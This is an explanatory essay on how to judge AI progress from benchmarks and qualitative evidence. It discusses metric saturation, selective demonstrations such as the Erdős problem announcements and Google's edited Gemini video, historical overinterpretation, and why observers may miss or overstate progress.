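# Judging AI progress from qualitative evidence: is rough consensus reliable?

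## What is qualitative evidence of AI progress, and why not rely on metrics alone?

Qualitative evidence of AI progress consists of descriptions, demonstrations and impressions rather than scores on a fixed scale. The release of a new model usually produces both scores and impressions. In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on an index of AI capability. A programmer trying the model that week might have told a colleague that it "feels" much better than the last one. The score comes from set tasks and a published procedure, and anyone can compare it with another model's score, but it means nothing to a person who does not know the scale. The programmer's remark is easy to understand and concerns real work, but it is nearly impossible to check because the colleague does not know what the programmer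 asked for, how often the model failed or how much "much better" is.

People still rely on such remarks because they want to judge overall progress, meaning the change in AI's abilities as a whole, and no metric captures that.

In a demonstration, the most public kind of qualitative evidence, a developer shows a model building a game or operating a computer, and the audience sees the result without running anything. Personal use lets observers choose the task, and many people try each new model on a few questions they know well, a habit called vibe-testing. A case report describes one episode or project in some detail. For example, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, described how their research group, Epoch AI, gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Interviews gather what users and developers have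 seen or expect. For *How do you measure an AI boom?*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, a reporter asked researchers how likely AI systems were to begin building ever better successors in 2026, and their answers ranged from under 1% to around 10%.

Expert opinion can also come from organised panels. Mogensen and Stockton's *Beyond benchmarks* describes a panel that regularly asks 100 to 200 AI experts, economists and proven forecasters for detailed predictions about AI. The kinds of evidence overlap, since an expert's opinion may rest on demonstrations and other people's reports. A number does not by itself make evidence quantitative. For example, a user who says that a model saved three hours is giving a figure that isn't based on a fixed scale.

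### Level, rate and distance

Someone who says "AI is progressing fast" may be talking about the level AI has reached, the rate at which that level is changing, or the distance left to human-level ability. People easily confuse these claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

A single demonstration is evidence of a system's ability at one point in time. It shows that the system did something once, but without an earlier attempt at the same task, it doesn't show how fast AI is improving. The programmer's remark is evidence of change between two versions. A model can be "much better" than its predecessor and still be poor, and estimating a rate of progress from the remark requires knowing the time between the versions and roughly how large the improvement was.

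Rapid improvement at a game doesn't show how close AI is to automating office work. Mantell and Stewart summarised work in which the best models had trouble beating *Slay the Spire*, a strategy video game, but half a year later won more than nine runs in ten at its base difficulty. In the same bulletin, they reported that AI could not yet automate Epoch AI's own jobs.

Evidence can establish the rate of AI progress more precisely than the level of capability. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026), re-examined estimates of the length of task that AI models can complete. Plausible errors in timing human workers could change those lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. This is because if task length grows as *h* = *h*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*), where *t*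 is time and *d* is the doubling time, multiplying every length by 2.3 changes *h*₀ but not *d*.

### The main metrics

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare AI models. One of the best known, MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), asks multiple-choice questions on subjects from history to genetics, and guessing would score 25%. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Timothy B. Lee (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93% legitimately.

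Time horizons replace the percentage with a unit that has a meaning outside the test. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed the measure at METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve:

P(success) = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

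Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. It describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. The model doesn't necessarily have a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and sometimes succeeded on the rest. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the newest models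 had reached roughly a human work week by November 2026.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, the source of the 174, fits one scale to many benchmarks, 41 of them by Epoch AI's count. Because many models have taken several of the same tests, Epoch can work out which tests are harder, and a model earns a higher index by doing well on the hard ones. For a model *m* and a benchmark *b*, the index assumes that

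score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b the benchmark's difficulty and α_b how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the scores at once. The units are arbitrary: Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch treats the scale as linear, so that a ten-point step should be equally "impressive" wherever it falls.

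Chatbot Arena, a website that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched in 2023, ranks AI models by visitors' impressions of their answers. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models side by side and votes for the better answer. The site reveals the names only after the vote. A statistical model then uses the votes to estimate how often each AI model would beat each of the others.

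### Why the metrics do not settle the matter

Epoch AI estimates that a benchmark usually lasts one to three years before scores cluster near the top and no longer distinguish models. Timothy B. Lee notes that leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% on MMLU since 2024, a range so narrow that the differences could be noise. METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, but in its February progress report it already called the larger set nearly saturated (METR, 2026).

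A saturated time-horizon test gives an imprecise estimate, because the upper bound depends on tasks that the model cannot do. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate to something like eight hours or 20. METR could say with some confidence that Opus 4.6 was better than earlier models, but not how much better, so it could not tell whether progress had sped up.

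Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task costs $8,000 or more, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs for weeks to do it. METR therefore often estimates how long a task would take a person. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), people had been timed on only five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add much longer tasks in the November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, but acknowledge in its full title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

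Metrics also depend on someone's judgment about which tasks to include. In its January revision, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mainly because estimates went down for older models and up for newer ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, and says it had no rigid rule for selecting them. A reader who saw only the two doubling times could have concluded that AI progress had sped up.

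How metrics are weighted matters as much as which ones are chosen. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 on the overall index by 166 to 164, while Fable led on software engineering by 167 to 164. Which model is ahead depends on how much software engineering should count. Claims about the speed of progress have the same problem. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies have aimed their training at these fields, where a computer can check the answers, and Epoch cautions that progress may not have accelerated as much in other areas.

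When a computer can't check the answer, the people who build metrics also rely on expert judgement. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers grade the results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that staff considered none of the designs useful, although the newest models had risen within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

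### Two hops from a score to a conclusion

Better tests would reduce these problems, but a deeper one would remain. A claim about AI progress requires two inferences. The first is from a measurement to the thing measured, such as from a score on some programming tasks to skill at tasks of that kind. The second is from the thing measured to what people care about, such as the ability to do a programmer's job, or capability in general. Luck, faulty questions and training aimed at the test weaken the first inference. The second is weaker when the job includes much that the test leaves out, and how well time-horizon tasks match real work is itself the subject of a long dispute.

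Rankings remain fairly reliable even when the links between a measure and what it stands for are weak. Suppose Anna answers 45 of 50 questions correctly on a driving theory test and Ben answers 30. Anna probably knows the rules better, and she is probably the better driver. Suppose also that the link from score to knowledge and the link from knowledge to driving each preserve the order of such a pair 80% of the time, with independent errors. The ranking by score then matches the ranking by driving ability 68% of the time, compared with 50% for a guess. Both links preserve the order in 64% of cases, and in another 4% both reverse it, which restores the original order.

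Test scores can rank AI models correctly without showing how much more capable one is than another. That would require capability to be proportional to the score. Suppose three successive models score 20, 40 and 60. If capability grows with the square of the score, their capabilities are 400, 1,600 and 3,600, and progress is speeding up. If it grows with the square root, they are about 4.5, 6.3 and 7.7, and progress is slowing down. The order is the same in both cases, but the middle model is four times as capable as the weakest under the first assumption and 1.4 times as capable under the second. We can't tell from the scores which assumption is right.

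The same thing happens with real metrics. When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. A model line that gained five points every year would look linear on Epoch's chart and exponential on METR's. Treating hours as a direct measure of capability leads to odd results, even though they seem the more natural unit. On Cotra's figures, the 50% horizon rose from about five hours with Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 with Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. That one upgrade would then have added more capability than the whole previous history of AI. Equal multiples of the horizon don't represent equal gains in capability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons with a more flexible curve and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute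 tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

Anthropic's safety policy now relies on a claim of this sort. It has a threshold that depends on whether overall capabilities are advancing twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to AI research, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. METR investigated the company's rate of progress, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's central estimate as roughly double the earlier rate, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. "Twice as fast" makes sense only on a scale where equal steps are equal amounts of progress. Part of the evidence is Anthropic's faster climb on Epoch's index, and it is an assumption that equal steps on that index are equal amounts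 of progress. Much of the other evidence is either not numerical or not public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

Even so, a benchmark score is better evidence than an anecdote. A benchmark gives every model the same tasks and counts failures as well as successes. If its makers publish the data, outsiders can find the faults and measure how much they matter, which nobody can do with an impression. Fithian and ErnestScribbler both checked METR's time horizons this way, and the doubling time held up, although ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had biased the results by hiring stronger people for the harder tasks. Even a rough metric can also help people correct their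 forecasts, if they predicted a number and not just that models would get "a lot better". Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally, but after seeing it she judged in March that her January forecasts had been much too conservative.

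## Why can impressive demonstrations exaggerate progress?

A demonstration can exaggerate progress in two separate ways. The audience may see an unrepresentative sample of what an AI system does (visibility bias), or it may infer too much from what it sees (overinterpretation), for example that a program that drafted one good contract could do a lawyer's job. A developer could remove the visibility bias by publishing every attempt, but viewers could still infer too much from the successes.

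### Successes without a denominator

Developers choose to demonstrate what went well. Users are also more likely to post a chatbot's astonishing answers online than its mediocre ones, and others then share those posts. An observer who follows AI through such posts sees many successes but rarely learns how many attempts, including failures, were behind them.

Suppose a model succeeds at a type of task 2% of the time. The probability that 100 independent attempts all fail is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the developer has about an 87% chance of getting at least one success to display. An audience shown only that success could not tell this model from one that succeeds 90% of the time. Showing more successes doesn't help much, because ten successes might come from 500 attempts at a 2% success rate or from 20 attempts at 50%.

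The number of attempts also affects how fast progress appears to be. If a model succeeds in 2% of attempts, and people make 100 attempts in one month and 1,000 in a later month, the expected number of successes rises from two to 20. Anyone judging the model by the number of announcements would think it had improved tenfold, even though it had not changed.

Editing can have the same effect as selection. In December 2023 Google released a video, *Hands-on with Gemini*, in which its new model seemed to watch a person's hands and talk about them in real time. Google had actually given the model still images and typed prompts. In one scene, the person silently made three hand shapes, and the model said that this was rock, paper, scissors. Google's blog post showed that the model had received pictures of all three gestures together, with a hint that they were part of a game. In a note under the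 video, Google disclosed that it had cut the delays and shortened the answers, but it did not mention the hint. The answers did come from the model, but viewers had good reason to overestimate its speed and underestimate how much help it needed.

### The Erdős problems

AI work on problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős is an unusually well documented case of visibility bias. The mathematician Thomas Bloom lists more than a thousand of these problems on a website and marks each as open or solved. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) explains that "open" roughly means only that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a solution and did not find one.

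In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke posted that OpenAI's GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems that were "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems. Weil deleted the post. Both posts described the same work, but Weil's called the problems "previously unsolved" rather than "listed as open".

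Some of the criticism exaggerated in the other direction. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had "simply scraped answers off the internet". Finding the papers was still useful. In their chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney note that mathematicians have wasted much effort on Erdős problems that someone had already solved. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher whose posts had helped start the confusion, later explained, in remarks quoted by the psychologist Gary Marcus, that he was excited about GPT-5 as a way to navigate existing knowledge, not as a discoverer of new results.

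The mistake soon happened again. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price gave batches of problems to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. On Christmas morning Barreto announced that the model had solved Problem 333 on its own. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled it in a 1977 paper. By 4 January Barreto and Price had a solution to Problem 728, for which nobody could find an earlier proof.

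Two weeks later, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) warned that people have little incentive to report a model's failures, and that such reports rarely spread. He pointed to a database in which Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven were recording failures as well as successes, and put the true success rate on Erdős problems at "a percentage point or two". With more than 600 problems open, that still means roughly six to 12 solutions, enough for a steady supply of announcements. Tao added that the solved problems were overwhelmingly at the easy end. Even this success rate needs to be treated with caution, because the database's site, *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, says that "solved" means only that a model produced output claiming a solution.

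The same week, The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported a solution to Problem 281 that Tao called "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open mathematical problem. Later that month, Feng and colleagues listed 281 among the problems whose announced solutions turned out to duplicate results already in the literature, though Tao had found the model's proof "rather different" from earlier ones.

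Feng and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind or working with it, also published one of the fullest accounts of failures. In December 2025 they ran an AI agent on all 700 Erdős problems then marked open. The agent's checker discarded all but 212 answers, and human mathematicians could give a definite grade to 200 of those. They found that 137 were fundamentally flawed and another 50 were technically correct but answered a question Erdős had not meant to ask, often a trivial one. The remaining 13 answered the intended question correctly, but eight of those problems already had solutions in the literature.

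| What counts as a success | Number | Share of 700 problems | Share of 200 graded answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technically correct | 63 | 9.0% | 31.5% |
| Correct answer to the intended question | 13 | 1.9% | 6.5% |
| Apparently new solution to all or part of a problem | 5 | 0.7% | 2.5% |

The same project could therefore have produced a headline figure from 0.7% to 31.5%. Nobody knows how many of the 488 answers the checker rejected were right, so the lower rates may be slightly too low. But the count of new solutions fell from nine to five as the team searched the literature, and was four by the time Quanta Magazine described the work. The team's experts thought none of the five was worth a research paper by itself.

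Much stronger results followed within months. In May 2026 Barreto, Price, Tao and other mathematicians published a solution to Problem 1196. The same month, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which mathematicians had generally believed. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Tim Gowers, a Fields Medallist, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, "without any hesitation". Anyone who had concluded from the October episode that AI could only look up old solutions had made the opposite error from the one Tao had warned about.

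Developers still did not consistently report how many problems their systems had tried and failed to solve. On 1 August OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) presented "a selection of ten results". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI gave a cost for each solution, under $2,000, but not the number of problems on which it had spent that much and failed. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown confirming that the company had tried other major problems without success. Later that month Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, complained that developers often leave out the number of attempts, the computing cost, the amount of human help and how much of a solution had already been published.

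In October, OpenAI published papers on 372 open problems, its largest release, and said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was also releasing statistics on the number attempted. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts that number at about 4,000, which gives a success rate of 9%. By OpenAI's own classification, 63% of the 372 were full solutions, so the rate for full solutions is nearer 6%. Leech and colleagues still call the result "insanely impressive", and rightly, since it includes full solutions to more than 230 open problems.

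A success rate also depends on who chose the problems. Tao describes First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contributed ten research problems they had solved but never published. Referees passed at least one AI solution for seven of the ten. In September, Adamczewski and Bloom reported a much lower success rate in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Bloom picked 68 conjectures from the open Erdős problems for their interest and difficulty, and five models each had one attempt at every conjecture with a budget of $300. The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68, or 3%, and the other four models settled none.

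Adamczewski and Bloom describe announced solutions as "a numerator without a denominator". Their fixed list supplies the denominator and also makes it possible to track change over time. All 68 conjectures were open in August. The benchmark's results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), counted 17 solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's October release. That count includes solutions by anyone, at any cost and with any amount of help, so it can't be compared with the 3% as a score. But Bloom chose the problems while all of them were still open, so he could not have picked them to make the results look better. In this case, the announcements were misleading about how often AI succeeded, but the impression of rapid progress was correct.

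### From one performance to a general ability

People can read too much into a demonstration even when nobody hides a failure. In January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed a computer translating more than 60 Russian sentences into English. The program had a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. Léon Dostert, who led the work at Georgetown, predicted that machines might translate in important fields within five years, perhaps three.

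Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who worked on machine translation in the 1950s, called the general mistake in such forecasts the first-step fallacy. People who get a computer to do something a little tend to treat the rest as a matter of time and engineering. He held that the first step, from not doing a thing at all to doing it a little, is much shorter than the remaining distance to doing it well. His best-known example from translation was the sentence "The box was in the pen". A reader knows that the pen must be a playpen, because a box doesn't fit inside a writing pen, but a dictionary and six rules of grammar don't contain that knowledge.

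In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that calling something a first step assumes that more steps of the same kind will lead to the goal, and that AI researchers were not justified in assuming this. His brother Stuart compared the early successes of AI to a monkey that climbs a tree and thinks it has made progress towards landing on the moon.

Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus criticised the inference from early demonstrations to eventual success, but in the case of translation, the conclusion turned out to be true. Computers now translate well and easily handle Bar-Hillel's example of the box and the pen. However, the Georgetown demonstration was a poor guide to when and how this would happen. It took some six decades, and the systems that succeeded learned from huge numbers of examples rather than building on the demonstration's six rules.

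In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, the economist Robin Hanson describes making this mistake himself. In 1983, as a 25-year-old physics graduate student, he read about dramatic new AI demonstrations and decided that human-level AI must be near. He left his studies and spent nine years in AI research. He now says that such demonstrations "have appeared every decade since 1950" and that people are bad at judging how far there is to go.

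Hanson was writing when GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news, and he put human-level AI at around 2150. The long record of false alarms is a good reason not to judge how close human-level AI is by how amazing demonstrations seem. It gives much less support to a late date, because people who can't judge from demonstrations how far away human-level AI is also can't conclude from them that it is far away. Hanson supported a late date with different evidence, the small share of the world's income that goes to AI. An observer who ignored every impressive demonstration would also have ignored the unit distance result.

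In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017), the roboticist Rodney Brooks explained why people easily mistake a system's performance on one occasion for competence, the general ability they would expect of a person who did the same thing. If someone says that a photograph shows people playing frisbee in a park, we can safely assume they know that people don't eat frisbees and roughly how far one flies. Brooks pointed out that the image-labelling programs of the time could produce the same caption even though they lacked this general knowledge. Inferring competence from performance usually works with people because we know which human abilities tend to occur together. AI systems have different combinations of abilities, so an observer has to test related abilities one by one.

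People are especially tempted to infer understanding when a program uses language. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described a program called ELIZA that imitated a psychotherapist. It searched the user's sentence for keywords, swapped "my" for "your" and "me" for "you", and returned the result as a statement or question. A user who typed "my boyfriend made me come here" got back "your boyfriend made you come here". Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. People now call this tendency to read understanding into a computer's words the ELIZA effect.

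People felt understood by ELIZA, a program that only rearranged their words, so feeling understood by a model is weak evidence that it understands, with a likelihood ratio not far above one. The ELIZA effect does not rule out understanding in today's models, which can do a great deal that ELIZA could not.

Even a correct answer to a well-chosen question can make a model seem more competent than it is. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. On a single try, the five best models got 96% to 98% right. When the researchers counted a question as passed only if a model was right every time, over repeated tries and slightly altered versions, the five models' average fell to 86%. A small error rate is enough to cause a drop of that size, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets five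 tries in a row right only 86% of the time (0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86).

Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks show the hardest tasks a model can do but miss the easy ones it fails. Demonstrations have the same limitation. But the 86% figure does not measure general reliability on easy tasks, because the researchers built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong. Nearly three-quarters of the errors involved visual perception, so a user who works only with text would probably see fewer failures.

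### "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence"

The best-known attempt to infer overall ability from demonstrations is *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, from March 2023. In it, Bubeck, then at Microsoft, and 13 colleagues reported on several months with an early version of GPT-4. They concluded that one could reasonably view it as an early, incomplete artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a person's.

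The researchers had good reason not to rely on benchmarks. OpenAI had not told them what data GPT-4 was trained on, so they had to assume that it included every published test, or something similar. They therefore invented tasks that GPT-4 was unlikely to have seen. In one, they asked the model, which at that stage produced only text, to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for describing diagrams in code. The drawing was crude but recognisable. The researchers then deleted the code for the horn, altered the rest and asked GPT-4 to put the horn back. It placed the horn on the head, which suggested that it could identify which code drew which part of the animal. They also made the original request three times over a month, while OpenAI was still training the model, and the drawings improved.

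The unicorn is better evidence of progress than most demonstrations because the same task was repeated. In some places the paper also reports a success rate. When the researchers asked GPT-4 for the answers to 100 sums of the form *a* × *b* + *c* × *d* with single-digit numbers, it got 58 right. For most examples, though, readers saw one conversation and had to trust that it was typical. The researchers called their approach subjective and informal.

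Critics mainly complained that nobody else could repeat the work. The public never had access to the version that Microsoft tested, and Bubeck said in a talk that the unicorns got worse once OpenAI began training the model for safety. Someone who tried the prompt and got a poor drawing could not tell whether the paper's claims were exaggerated or the model had changed. Marcus objected that without knowing the training data, outsiders could not check that the tasks were new. Maarten Sap, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told the New York Times that companies were using the research paper format for public relations.

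These objections show that the evidence was hard to check, not that the claims about GPT-4's abilities were false. Millions of people soon used GPT-4 and found for themselves that it could write code, explain jokes and pass exams. The claim that such a wide range of impressive performances showed "sparks" of general intelligence was harder to assess, because the paper named no result that would have counted against that claim.

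Testing a model on novel tasks guards against memorisation, but researchers can then pick the best examples to show. A fixed benchmark prevents this, but it may have leaked into the training data. Adamczewski and Bloom's list of open problems avoids both difficulties, at least in mathematics, because it fixes the tasks in advance and they had no known answers for a model to memorise.

### What one checked success establishes

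One checked success is still enough to refute the claim that no AI system can do a certain thing, however many earlier attempts failed, because that claim covers every system and every attempt.

The proof of VP ≠ VNP is a clear example. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of it on 23 November 2026. The problem, an algebraic relative of whether P equals NP, had been open since the late 1970s. It reduces to comparing two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid, the determinant and the permanent. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a grid with *n* rows, each is a sum of the same *n*! products, except that some of the determinant's terms have a minus sign. The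 minus signs allow a shortcut that lets a computer find the determinant in roughly *n*³ steps. The theorem establishes that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent, which needs a number of additions and multiplications that grows faster than any polynomial in *n*.

Both companies supplied versions of their proofs in Lean, which either accepts or rejects a proof, so clever editing can't make a failed proof look successful as it might in a video. People still have to confirm that the formal statement is the one mathematicians care about, since the Google DeepMind project produced 50 answers that were correct but meaningless. Specialists know the statement of VP ≠ VNP well, and the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called the theorem the year's most important result in his field so far. AI systems can therefore settle a central question that experts had failed to answer for more than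 four decades, even if the companies had many failures they didn't disclose.

Nobody can tell from the proof how often the systems can do such things, because it does not record how many other problems they tried, how many attempts at this one failed or how much people helped. Adamczewski and Bloom's further experiments with GPT-6 Astra, which used larger budgets and varied set-ups, show that similar successes can come at very different rates. The model settled Problem 74 in all six attempts and Problem 126 in all four, but Problems 548 and 571 in only one of three attempts each. An announcement of any of these four solutions would have looked much the same. The model also made 172 attempts on 56 other conjectures and settled none.

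How much the success rate matters depends on the task. A theorem needs proving only once, and the checker rejects failed proofs with little effort. Adamczewski and Bloom calculate that at $300 an attempt and a 3% success rate, an important open problem costs about $10,000 to solve, which they consider modest. A model that read medical scans correctly 3% of the time would be useless, and even one that was right 97% of the time might be unsafe to rely on alone, because a doctor would have to read all the scans again to find the errors.

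## Why do observers miss progress that has happened?

Visibility bias can also hide progress. Some people never test AI on the tasks where it has improved. Others cannot tell a good answer from a better one, or have grown so used to good AI that they judge the same answers more harshly than before. All of them may underestimate overall progress even if they describe their experience honestly.

### Gains that most users never test

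In November 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested that making models bigger no longer improved them as much as it once had. The Information and Bloomberg reported similar slowdowns at Google and Anthropic, and many articles declared that AI had hit a wall. On 20 December OpenAI announced o3, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before answering. It achieved record scores on some of the hardest tests in mathematics, programming and science. In his TIME essay *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* (2025), Garrison Lovely observed that many mainstream news sites did not mention o3 in the following weeks. Around the time of the announcement, the Wall Street Journal, WIRED and the New York Times ran headlines suggesting that AI was slowing down.

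Lovely argued that observers missed the progress because AI had improved mainly at things most people never ask it to do. In June 2023 the best model scored barely above chance on the hardest set of PhD-level science questions, written so that a web search wouldn't help. By September 2024 OpenAI's o1 had overtaken human experts on them, and o3 did better still. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix real faults in open-source software, the top score rose from 4.4% to about 72% in a year. A person who used a chatbot to write emails would not have noticed either improvement, but might well have seen it miscount the letters in "strawberry".

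The reports of a slowdown had some basis. Sutskever was talking about one way of improving models, and o3's gains came largely from another. Journalists also had some reason for caution, because the public could not use o3 until 2025. Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, recalls that o3's December results were shocking but that the eventual release was slow and underwhelming by comparison. Lovely allowed that the year's gains might be smaller than the jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and TIME later removed his reference to a paper that MIT had retracted. The mistake in the headlines was to treat diminishing returns from one training method as a slowdown in AI as a whole.

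How capable AI seems depends heavily on the kind of work a person gives it. METR (2026) reports that time horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. That gap is between five and seven doublings, or roughly three to four years of progress at one doubling every seven months. So even if AI improves equally fast at software and computer use, someone who judges it by how well it clicks through a website sees about what a programmer saw three or four years earlier.

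Many people also judge AI by an old or weak model without knowing it. In April 2026 Willison (2026) pointed out that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older model than the rest of the product, even though people expect an AI they can talk with to be the smartest one. When asked how recent its knowledge was, voice mode gave a date two years in the past. In August 2025 Willison (2025) quoted figures from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on daily use of reasoning models. Before GPT-5 came out, 7% of Plus subscribers and fewer than 1% of free users used them, so on a typical day nearly everyone using ChatGPT was using the kind of model that had improved least. After the release, the shares rose to 24% and 7%.

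### The observer's own ceiling

Someone who uses the newest model every day can still miss an improvement they have no way to check. A person who can't follow a proof, for example, can't tell a correct one from one that merely looks convincing. Suppose a user can judge the quality of answers only up to 50 on some scale, and everything above that looks equally good. If one model's answers are worth 60 and its successor's are worth 90, both look like 50 to the user, who reports that nothing has changed.

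Observers can miss progress when a task leaves no room for improvement. Once a model correctly converts a recipe from ounces to grams, a more intelligent model can't do better. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5*, argued that intelligence no longer limits many everyday uses of chatbots, so further gains are rarer, subtler and harder to notice. Altman had said that chatbots like ChatGPT "are not going to get much better" but that AI models were "still getting better at a rapid rate", and Mowshowitz interpreted this in the same way.

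Improvements in reliability are especially easy to miss. Suppose one model gets one answer in 100 wrong and its successor gets one in 1,000 wrong. A user who asks each model 20 questions has about an 80% chance of seeing no mistakes (0.99²⁰ × 0.999²⁰ ≈ 0.80), and so no difference between the models. A company that sends each model a million questions would get about 10,000 wrong answers from the first and 1,000 from the second.

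The observer's ceiling argument is easy to abuse, since a company could defend any disappointing model by claiming its users aren't clever enough to appreciate it. The argument therefore needs support from a check that doesn't depend on the user's understanding, such as whether a program runs or whether Lean accepts a proof. A ceiling also doesn't explain why people sometimes find a new model worse than the old one, as many did with GPT-5.

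### GPT-5 and the case for a plateau

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 after more than two years of anticipation. New Scientist concluded that its modest gains suggested progress was slowing, and the Financial Times asked whether AI was "hitting a wall". The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport made the most careful case for a plateau, in an article for the New Yorker and a companion essay. In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, Newport attributed the large improvements in GPT-3 and GPT-4 to pretraining, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. Companies had made the models larger and trained them on more text. After GPT-4, doing so produced smaller gains, so companies turned to post-training, which refines a pretrained model for particular kinds of task. Newport compared pretraining to building a car and post-training to souping it up.

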